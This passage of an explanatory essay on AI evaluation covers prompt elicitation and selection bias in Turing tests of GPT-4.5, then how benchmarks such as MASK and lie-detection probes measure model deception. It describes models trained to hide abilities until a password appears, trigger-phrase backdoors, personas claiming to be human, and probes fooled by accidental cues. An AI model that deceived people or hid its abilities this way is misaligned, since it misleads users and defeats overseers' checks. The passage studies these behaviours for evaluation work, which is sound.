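| Best searched score | max w(*m*, *p*) over the prompts *p* in *S* | How well it can do when someone tries to bring out its best |

Here *p*₀ is the default prompt, *q*(*p*) is the share of real conversations that use prompt *p*, and *S* is the set of prompts the testers tried.

The default score is the easiest to repeat, as long as the testers say which system prompt they used as *p*₀. An empty prompt and a company's own chat prompt can give different results. The Turing tests didn't measure the default score, because even the no-persona baseline gave GPT-4.5 special instructions.

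The deployment average suits someone who wants to know how often a product misleads its users. Calculating it requires *q*, which companies rarely publish, and the average can hide rare but serious cases. If one conversation in a hundred used the persona prompt and the rest used the no-persona baseline, the average win rate would be 35.8%, almost the same as the baseline's, even though the model would be much more convincing in the persona conversations.

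The best searched score matters most for misuse, because a fraudster chooses the prompt. It is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If *p̂* is the prompt that the testers picked, then

w(*m*, *p̂*) ≤ max over *S* ≤ max over all prompts

Adding prompts to *S* can raise the maximum but never lower it, and nobody can try every prompt. Further training or access to tools may raise the score again. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. For that paper, researchers trained models to hide an ability until a password appeared, then tested methods of uncovering the ability. Such a model can score low on every prompt a tester tries and still have the ability.

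A high score therefore shows that a model can do a task, while a low score may only reflect the prompt. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with one prompt, so it can win most games of this kind, even though it won only 36% with another.

The number of attempts matters too. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, recommends letting a model try many times when a real attacker could do so. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *w*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. At a win rate of 35.5%, that chance is 73% after three attempts, the same as for a single attempt with the persona prompt. This is only an illustration, since a scammer who writes to strangers one at a time isn't playing a three-party game, but it shows that a low score per attempt is not always reassuring.

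### The counts for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa

Jones and Bergen gave the same two prompts to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, which makes it possible to see how much a comparison of models depends on the prompt. For a win rate ŵ from *n* games, a rough 95% interval is

ŵ ± 1.96 √(ŵ(1 − ŵ)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference between two win rates is the square root of the sum of their ŵ(1 − ŵ)/*n* values. The table combines the undergraduates with the Prolific workers.

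| | No-persona baseline | Persona prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 50 of 141: 35.5% (28 to 43) | 185 of 254: 72.8% (67 to 78) | +37.4 (28 to 47) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 47 of 123: 38.2% (30 to 47) | 139 of 247: 56.3% (50 to 62) | +18.1 (7 to 29) |
| GPT-4.5 minus LLaMa | −2.8 (−14 to 9) | +16.6 (8 to 25) | +19.3 (5 to 34) |

With the baseline prompt, either model could be somewhat better, but with the persona prompt GPT-4.5 is clearly ahead. The last cell is the difference between the two gains (the interaction). Its interval excludes zero, so no fixed correction would convert a baseline score into a persona score.

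Which comparison of the two models is relevant depends on the question, so neither is the true ranking. Someone choosing a model for a role-playing app needs the persona column. The baseline column shows no clear difference in how well the models work out for themselves how to seem human.

The intervals are a little too narrow because the formula treats every game as independent, but the same 284 people played all the games. A poor judge may be wrong several times, and a witness who writes stiffly may lose to several machines.

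Each interrogator met the persona version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so repeat interrogators add little uncertainty to its 73%. Repeat witnesses add slightly more. This version appeared in about a quarter of all games, so a witness who met it in one of their four games would meet it again 0.75 times on average in the other three. The usual correction multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 + 0.75ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of two games with the same witness. Even if ρ were 0.2, the interval would be only 7% wider. If a few people had each judged 20 games against the same machine, the same correlation would make the interval more than twice as wide.

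The judges also come from particular groups. Giunti and Garavaglia calculate the gap for GPT-4.5 separately for each group and get 33.4 points with the Prolific workers and 41.5 with the undergraduates. The 8-point difference is uncertain by about 19 points either way, so the two gaps are compatible. But w depends on the judges as well as on the model and the prompt, and neither group represents everyone who might meet a chatbot.

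The intervals in the table don't account for the choice of prompt. The experiment used only one persona prompt, and another might have done better or worse by more than the width of the intervals. Jones and Bergen write that their earlier work suggests many kinds of prompt do fairly well in Turing tests. But the 37 points are the effect of this one prompt and give only a rough idea of what a typical persona prompt would do.

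### The bias from picking the best prompt

Trying several prompts and reporting the best one makes a model look better than it is. Suppose that a team writes five persona prompts, each with a true win rate of exactly 50%, and tries each in 30 games. Luck will make some prompts look better than others. The standard error of each rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points, and the highest of five such rates is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true one:

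50% + 1.16 × 9.1 ≈ 61%

The team would report that its machine beat real people at seeming human, when the interrogators had only been guessing. If the team had also tested an equally good baseline prompt, but only once, it would on average find an 11-point persona effect that did not exist.

The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of games. The table gives the expected best rate when every prompt has a true rate of 50%.

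| Prompts tried | 30 games each | 100 games each | 300 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| 5 | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| 35 | 69% | 61% | 56% |

The last row is relevant because Jones and Bergen explored five prompts and seven models, or up to 35 combinations. With 30 games for each, the best combination might have reached 69%, uncomfortably close to 73%, even if all of them had a true rate of 50%.

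Their 73% does not have this bias, because they chose the prompt first and then tested it in new games, with undergraduates and then with Prolific workers. Any luck that helped the prompt get chosen would not carry over to those games. Machine-learning researchers follow the same rule when they adjust a system on one set of examples and report its score on another.

Prompts usually differ in quality, so a winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true rates of a team's prompts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team plays 30 games with each, which adds chance variation with a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. The real share of the variation is then 10²/(10² + 9.1²), or about 55%. A prompt that scores 20 points above the group average should score only about 11 points above it in a new test. That drop wouldn't mean that the model had got worse or that the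 new judges were sharper.

Fresh games remove the bias, but a better prompt among the five may still have lost the trial through bad luck. The 73% is a fair estimate for the winning prompt, but only a lower bound for the best prompt Jones and Bergen could have used.

The result of a comparison also depends on whether testers search equally hard for the best prompt on each side. The persona prompt had won a trial, but the researchers apparently did not try to improve the baseline. A careful search for the best prompt without a character might have narrowed the gap, for example if the typing rules alone were enough.

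GPT-5 had the opposite disadvantage in the fifteen-minute games. Its prompt was the one that had done best in a trial run before GPT-5 was released, so a prompt chosen for GPT-5 might have raised its result above 59%.

Older results are harder to interpret in this respect. Jones and Bergen (2023) state in the abstract of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the best-performing GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7% of games. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how many prompts were tested and whether the same games were used both to pick the best prompt and to score it. If they were, that prompt would probably score lower in a repeat.

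### Who earned the pass

A person, not GPT-4.5, came up with the shy 19-year-old persona. Critics can therefore credit the prompt's writers with part of the 73% and say that the model passed the test with help.

Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA also depended on instructions that a person wrote, and that training a model to behave the same way without a prompt "would not lead to substantively different conclusions". It would be odd if moving the same guidance from the prompt into the model's parameters changed our conclusion about whether the machine can pass.

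Interrogators could ask anything, and the persona prompt contained answers to very few of their questions. The model had to invent the rest in character, quickly and without contradicting itself. By contrast, a prompt that listed the answers to an arithmetic test would raise a model's score to 100% without demonstrating any ability at arithmetic. GPT-4.5 did much better than LLaMa with the same persona prompt, so the model's own ability mattered too.

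The persona prompt supplied a judgement about what sort of person would convince an interrogator, and neither model showed that it could make that judgement with the baseline prompt. GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona prompt is good evidence that it can play a convincing character, but not that it can choose one. Its 36% with the baseline prompt is only weak evidence that it can't choose one, because assistant training may have suppressed the ability. Jones and Bergen accept that the baseline's failure is "nevertheless significant".

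The reply is right about what a machine can do, which was Turing's question, and about misuse. The prompt is public, so a fraudster can copy it without knowing whose idea it was. Jones told UC San Diego that "it's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans", and a trial of only five prompts was enough to find one that worked.

If a developer claims that a model can pursue a goal without supervision, a score that depended on a person's choice of strategy overstates what the model would achieve alone. A test of that claim should give the model the goal and as much time as it would have in use, and let it plan. The amount of help also matters. Many users could reproduce a result that took five attempts. A result that took 10,000 automated attempts and a specialist's time is weaker evidence of what ordinary users could achieve, though it still counts as something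 the model can do.

### How evaluators look for a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model. Evaluators do it mainly because a low score can come from a poor prompt. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside organisations that test models. It covers automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers.

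The guide distinguishes producing answers from grading them. Evaluators should always use the same grading criteria and the same graders, or they will mistake a change in grading for a change in the model. Whether they should also use the same prompt for every model depends on their purpose. To find out what models are capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to each one, since testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

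One example in the guide confusingly says to hold prompts constant to test whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, but such a test has to vary the prompt and hold everything else constant. The underlying advice still makes sense, and the design of the Turing tests fits it. The same pool of judges assessed every model, and the two main models were each tested with both prompts.

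The guide also says that a test should reflect the conditions in which people will use the model. For a customer service product, that means using prompts and conversations like the real ones, which points to the deployment average as the measure. The network says evaluators can still use elicitation there, but they have to check that the model would perform the same way in practice.

According to the guide, too little elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate a model, while too much can overfit the prompt to the particular test items, so that its advantage disappears on others. Evaluators who improve a prompt step by step should record what they changed each time, why, and how the score moved. Without that record, readers can't judge how much of a high score came from refining the prompt.

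A thorough search for the best prompt requires many games with human judges. Near a 50% win rate, a team needs about 390 games with each of two prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. Testing five prompts would take nearly 2,000 games, about twice as many as Jones and Bergen analysed across both five-minute experiments. With fewer games, a team can still rule out bad prompts, but it will often pick the worse of two good ones.

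Machine judges would make the search cheaper, because a team could run thousands of conversations past a language model and keep the prompts whose output it classified as human. But machine judges and people respond to different cues, so the search might find text that fools only the machine. The network's guide says evaluators should check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. For a Turing test, the sensible compromise is to use machine judges to narrow down the candidate prompts and leave the final score to people who have never seen the candidates.

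*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prompting alongside other techniques, such as giving a model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. That range covers the whole set of techniques, so it does not show that a persona would help with ordinary test questions, where the benchmark studies mostly found small effects or none.

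The institute gives its researchers a checklist, which says they should set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material from leaking into prompt development. They report what failed as well as what worked, which saves colleagues from repeating failed attempts and gives a fairer picture of how hard the search was. The institute acknowledges that parts of the work are still a craft, and that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The persona prompt's unequal effect on GPT-4.5 and LLaMa is a small example of poor transfer between models.

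Elicitation also helps the institute to model attackers, who differ in skill, specialist knowledge and computing power. Each kind of attacker has a different set *S*. An impatient amateur may try two prompts, while an organised group may try hundreds and also retrain an open model. A single "best score" is therefore incomplete unless the report states which kind of attacker it represents.

METR tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Its *Autonomy evals guide* addresses the gap between a model's measured score and what it might achieve with further elicitation. One way to estimate that gap without doing all that elicitation is to separate spurious failures, which an evaluator could easily fix, from failures that reflect a limit of the model. Suppose a model gets ten answers wrong on a chemistry test, four of them because it refused to reply. An evaluator who treats refusals as fixable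 would estimate how many of those four the model could have answered correctly. METR warns that this method can overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

When a model loses a Turing test by admitting that it is an AI, the failure is clearly spurious, because one line in the prompt largely prevents it. Losing because the model sounds like an assistant is harder to classify. It looks like a limit on the model's capabilities if only the baseline prompt is tested, but like a fixable habit after a better prompt. An evaluator who had seen only the 36% baseline result could not have known which it was, so there is good reason to try a few very different prompts before deciding that a model can't do something.

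*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two common ways to test what a model can do. Evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help without refusing, or they can train a model further on the specific dangerous task. Further training takes more work but does not depend on someone finding the right words. To find out how convincing a model could be at its best, a team could train it on human chat transcripts and compare the result with its best prompt. If the trained model were much more convincing, that would show that the prompt search had stopped too early.

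### What a report should state

Existing guidance already covers the basics. The Australian government's summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, tells evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them. When a score depends heavily on the prompt, a report should also include:

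- The full text of every prompt behind a published score, including the parts that all conditions share. Without the shared text, a reader could mistake the no-persona baseline for an unprompted model.
- Which of the three scores the figure estimates. For a deployment average, the report should say where the mix of prompts came from.
- How many prompts and models the team tried, how many games or questions it used for each, and how the losing prompts did.
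- Whether the final score comes from new participants or questions, and whether the team searched as hard for a good baseline.
- The scores of every model under every prompt in the comparison. A table that sets one model with a persona beside another without it compares two things at once.
- The counts, with intervals that allow for people who took part more than once.
- Who the judges were, and how real people and a weak machine did with the same judges.

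Jones and Bergen meet most of these conditions, but their main text omits the scores of the four prompts that lost the trial, which would help readers judge how unusual the winner was. The result would be evidence about such prompts in general if all five did about equally well, but mainly about the winning prompt's teenage persona if the other four failed.

A short summary can still include the conditions that matter. A summary of the five-minute games might read: "Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%) with a persona prompt chosen from five in an earlier trial, and in 50 of 141 (35%) with a prompt that told it to pass as human but gave it no character."

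## What persona tests show about deception

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people", because a model that wins a game leads someone to believe, falsely, that it is a person. Jones told UC San Diego that "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models". Taken together, the two remarks make four assumptions:

- The interrogator ends up with a false belief.
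- The model's words cause that belief.
- The model had an instruction to cause it.
- The model represents the claim to be human as false.

Causing a false belief is enough for deception in a loose sense. Most definitions of lying also require the speaker to think the statement is false.

### Testing the four assumptions

An interrogator who picks the machine does not necessarily believe that it is human, because the game forces a choice and someone with no idea has to guess. Suppose that the interrogator really takes the machine for the human in a share *f* of games, recognises it in a share *k*, and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. The win rate *w* is then

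w = f + (1 − f − k)/2, which gives f − k = 2w − 1

GPT-4.5 won 72.8% of its games with the persona prompt, so *f*, the share of games in which the interrogator falsely believed the model was human, was at least 46%, with a rough 95% interval of 35% to 57% for that minimum. For LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, the minimum was 13%. A model that wins half of its games passes the test, even though all of its interrogators may have been guessing. A pass alone is therefore not evidence that a model produced any false beliefs, though GPT-4.5's win rate is good evidence that it produced many.

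The judges and the model were the same under both prompts, so the gap between the results is good evidence that the model's words caused the beliefs. But it takes very little to cause a false belief, since even ELIZA's rudeness convinced some interrogators that they were talking to a human.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale from research on animals to separate such cases. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently if she expected something else. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for behaviour like the poker player's.

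To find out whether a model bluffs in this sense, a researcher has to change what the other person seems to believe and see whether the model changes its tactics. In a Turing test, for example, some interrogators could complain that the witness types too neatly while others don't. Jones and Bergen's interrogators wrote whatever they liked, so the win rates don't show whether GPT-4.5 was responding to their suspicions or just keeping to a style that happened to work.

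Both prompts instructed the model to deceive. The interrogators had agreed to play a game and knew that one witness was a machine trying to pass as a person. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of what a model can do for a fraudster who gives it the same instruction.

Nobody measured whether GPT-4.5 represented its claims as false, and outsiders no longer can because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. The closest evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 10 historical figures and 5 typical people of past eras, then tested it with claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

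Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They found that a persona prompt changed the model's output but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. The persona did have some effect on that representation, because the probe scored falsehoods the character would believe as less false than ones he would reject.

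This suggests that a model playing a 19-year-old may still represent itself as an AI, but the evidence is indirect. The probe covered historical claims rather than claims about the speaker, and the researchers supplied the statements instead of having the model produce them in character. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probe may track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

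Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.

### Skill at imitation and willingness to deceive

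Both prompts in the Turing tests told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The 37-point gap between them therefore measures skill at imitation, not willingness to deceive. A model that hides its nature only when told to could produce the same two win rates as a model that does so unasked.

Researchers call what a model can do under some instruction its capability, and what it tends to do under ordinary ones its propensity. A test of willingness to deceive measures a propensity, and it needs a different design from the Turing test:

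- The system prompt says nothing about hiding that the speaker is an AI.
- A user with a reason to care asks sincerely whether they are talking to a person.
- Software assigns the personas at random from a large set, with some conversations getting none.
- The researchers record whether the model admits to being an AI, evades the question or claims to be human.

The personas should not state that the character is human, because the answer would then partly measure obedience to the prompt. The prompt about Tom in the audit by Gausen and colleagues did state this. The question should also be direct, such as "Are you an AI?"

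Diep came close to this design, since his professional personas did not tell the models to conceal that they were AI. But he asked about expertise, not identity, and his prompts gave the characters human careers. He calls the invented medical training "credential fabrication" and does not claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. His results also show why testing only one persona can mislead. When asked the opening question, models disclosed that they were AI 35.4% of the time as a financial adviser and 3.8% of the time as a neurosurgeon.

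*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) comes closer to the number of personas that such a test needs, with 36 roles in five wordings each. Some roles are deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and others are sincerely ignorant, such as an honest novice. The ignorant roles are a useful control because they can give false answers without lying. A language model judged whether each answer was fully in role, and the number that were ranged from 47 for a "coverup operator" to 126 for a "gatekeeper", apparently out of 150. Researchers therefore have to check that the model adopted a persona before they conclude that the persona had no effect.

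### Who lies when a character says something false

Suppose GPT-4.5, playing the shy gamer, tells an interrogator that it is 19. Whether it has lied depends on the definition of lying, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, judge every statement against what the default assistant would say. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, they count it as a lie, even though the statement fits the character. Their reason is practical, since users see the same false content whatever produced it. They contrast this with a definition used by Kretschmar and colleagues, under which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false.

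Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add the condition that the speaker must intend the listener to accept the statement as true. This excludes actors and novelists, because their audiences know that the false statements are fiction. Smith and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that a model playing a deceptive character may have no intent to deceive that a detector could find. On Shanahan's role-play account, too, the character would be the one lying.

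| Researchers | What they require | GPT-4.5's claim to be 19 |
|---|---|---|
| von Klinski and colleagues | The statement contradicts the default assistant's belief | A lie |
| Kretschmar and colleagues | The model believes the statement to be false | A lie if the model still represented itself as an AI, which is unknown |
| Ren and colleagues | The model believes it to be false and intends the listener to accept it | A lie if that was so and an instructed goal counts as an intention |
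| Smith and colleagues, on strategic deception | A systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something | Unclear; it could be role play or obedience |
| Shanahan and colleagues | Not a definition of lying; the model plays a character | The character's lie |

Smith and colleagues point out that apparent deception may just be a model following instructions, in which case the intent to mislead belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. But the prompt supplies only part of the deception, because the researchers chose the aim but GPT-4.5 had to make up most of its false answers itself.

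What the listener knows also matters, and the model often can't tell what that is. The same invented biography is fiction in a game, a permitted bluff in a Turing test and fraud on a dating site. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition is the most useful for protecting users because it doesn't depend on the model's motives. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish obedient role play from a model deceiving its developers for its own ends, so it is a poor guide to that danger, which concerns Smith and colleagues.

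### How honesty tests separate belief from assertion

A false answer can be a mistake, so a test of lying has to establish what the model believes. MASK, a benchmark of 1,500 examples by Ren and colleagues, asks about the same fact in two ways. Each example has a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by making it a press officer who wants poverty to look rare. Separate neutral prompts establish the model's belief by asking for the fact three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent.

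A language model then converts each answer into a value for the proposition. The tested model has lied if the value it asserts under pressure differs from the one it gives consistently under neutral questioning. A model that believes something untrue and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

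The usual score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, so a model can score well by dodging the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, for a score of 73.4%. But no model in the study was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude's score came from evasions, refusals and missing beliefs.

AI developers have adopted MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses it to measure deception, which it defines as the rate at which the model lies. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, gives MASK scores for three 2026 Claude models. The table shows these scores converted to lie rates, assuming Anthropic calculated them as Ren and colleagues did.

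| Model | Examples with a lie | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

The newer Claude models lie much less often on this test. Some of the change may be limited to the test, because its public examples have been available since 2025 and a developer can train a model to be honest in similar situations. Scores may also come from different versions of the benchmark. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified", which, judging by its name, is a corrected version, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

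GPT-4.5 lied in 43.5% of MASK examples and won 73% of its Turing test games when given a persona. These figures aren't interchangeable, though people could call either one its deception rate. The MASK figure measures how often the model contradicted under pressure what it had said elsewhere, and the Turing test figure measures how well it followed an instruction to pass as human.

Ren and colleagues left out clear role play and obviously fictional settings, because a model may not mean what it says there as true. They also avoided prompts that present new evidence for a falsehood, because these might change the model's belief. They relied on scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, and did not check each answer for intent.

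Some role play remains in MASK. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, says that 27% of the examples use a system prompt that gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In one example, the model is an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks about a possible security breach. Smith and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing how it snapped to attention, and then assured him that everything was safe. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation as real.

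Several Google models were asked whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use, and most judged most kinds much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's score. The model might lie more because it treats the scene as fiction, or less because it has learned that honesty tests look like this.

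One check is to end the role and ask again. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and its reports of whether it had lied matched the MASK benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. Smith and colleagues found that telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" after a MASK prompt almost always returned it to its own identity. A model that drops a claim so easily probably did not believe it. But this check would miss a model that kept up a lie after the role ended.

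Other tests use different ways to establish what a model believes. Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one part in which the researchers trained each model to answer wrongly when the prompt began with a trigger phrase, such as a formal greeting, and correctly otherwise. In another part, the system prompt instructs the model to be honest or to deceive.

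von Klinski and colleagues work directly with personas. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half as the default assistant and half as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept a question only if the default assistant answered it correctly in five samples, so the model had demonstrably known the truth.

They used these answers to test lie-detection probes built by other researchers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer had come after the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after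 the same persona prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, which means that both tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

The researchers suspected that the probes had learned to detect obedience. In the probes' training data, honest answers usually followed the instructions, but under a persona prompt, a false answer does. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, scored 0.98 in both conditions. It may still depend on other accidental cues, and the researchers say current lie detectors are far from reliable. Until they improve, looking inside a model won't settle whether a persona's claim is a lie.

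### Two mistakes in safety testing

Tests that measure deception only under the default assistant character may underestimate it under a business's persona, as the disclosure audits repeatedly found. Claude Opus 4.6 lied in only about 10% of MASK examples, yet in the *RealityTest* audit it hardly ever disclosed that it was an AI once a prompt told it not to. Both results can hold because evasive answers count neither as lies in MASK nor as disclosure in the audit. But a buyer who saw only the MASK score could easily expect the product to identify itself as an AI.

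A high score under an instructed persona does not show how a model behaves when nobody asks it to deceive. For example, GPT-4.5's win rate does not show that it tells ordinary users it is a person. A popular test of deception has a similar weakness. It tells the model to play a trading bot called Alpha, which gets an insider tip and then has to report to its boss. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that lies in this test is deceiving its overseer or playing the role it was given.

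Sturgeon and colleagues' results show that a model's outward behaviour can be a misleading guide to how much it has changed internally. They trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, and it answered identity questions in character 98.4% of the time. On an internal scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, falsehoods those characters believed moved up by only 0.05. They trained another copy in a way that causes emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow training. Only 6% of its answers to open questions counted as misaligned, but false claims about historical atrocities moved up by 0.28 on the same scale.

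Testers can also misuse the argument that context matters. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above xAI's limit of 50%. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. How much a score matters does depend on how people will use the model, but xAI's argument does not show that the model is honest in coding work, where it could falsely report that its program passed the tests, so its honesty there still needs to be measured.

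### A two-by-two example

A small experiment can separate these questions. Suppose researchers run 400 conversations with one model, with or without a persona and with or without an instruction to conceal that it is an AI. They randomly assign 100 conversations to each of the four combinations. In every conversation, the user says they are about to pay a deposit and sincerely asks whether they are talking to a real person. The invented figures show the number of replies in which the model claims to be human.

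| | Not told to conceal | Told to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | 2 | 60 |
| **Persona chosen at random** | 30 | 90 |

A safety test of the default assistant would give a rate of 2%, and a test with an instructed persona would give 90%. Jones and Bergen's two prompts both belong in the right-hand column, because a model can't pass as human without concealing that it is an AI, although the researchers measured judges' verdicts and not the model's claims. In that column, the persona adds 30 points, but the prompt already tells the model to hide that it is an AI. The left-hand column shows the model's willingness to hide it, because there the persona raises the rate from 2% to 30% without any instruction to hide anything.

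Suppose a second model has the same figures, except that only 3 replies claim to be human when it has a persona but no order to conceal. The two models would get identical results on the default test, the instructed test and the comparison within the right-hand column. With 100 conversations, the 95% intervals for the condition where they differ are roughly 21% to 39% for the first model and 1% to 9% for the second, so even this small experiment would distinguish them.

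The 30% would mean little if every conversation used the same persona. With 20 personas and five conversations each, the 30% might be the average of ten personas that claim to be human 60% of the time and ten that never do. The researchers should therefore publish the rate for each persona and calculate the interval from the variation between personas. That interval would be wider than the one above.

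The second model rarely claims to be human unless instructed to, so a regulator or an AI company could find most of its deception by searching system prompts for that instruction. The first model would tell 30% of customers that it was a person even with system prompts that contain nothing suspicious, so the same search would miss those cases.
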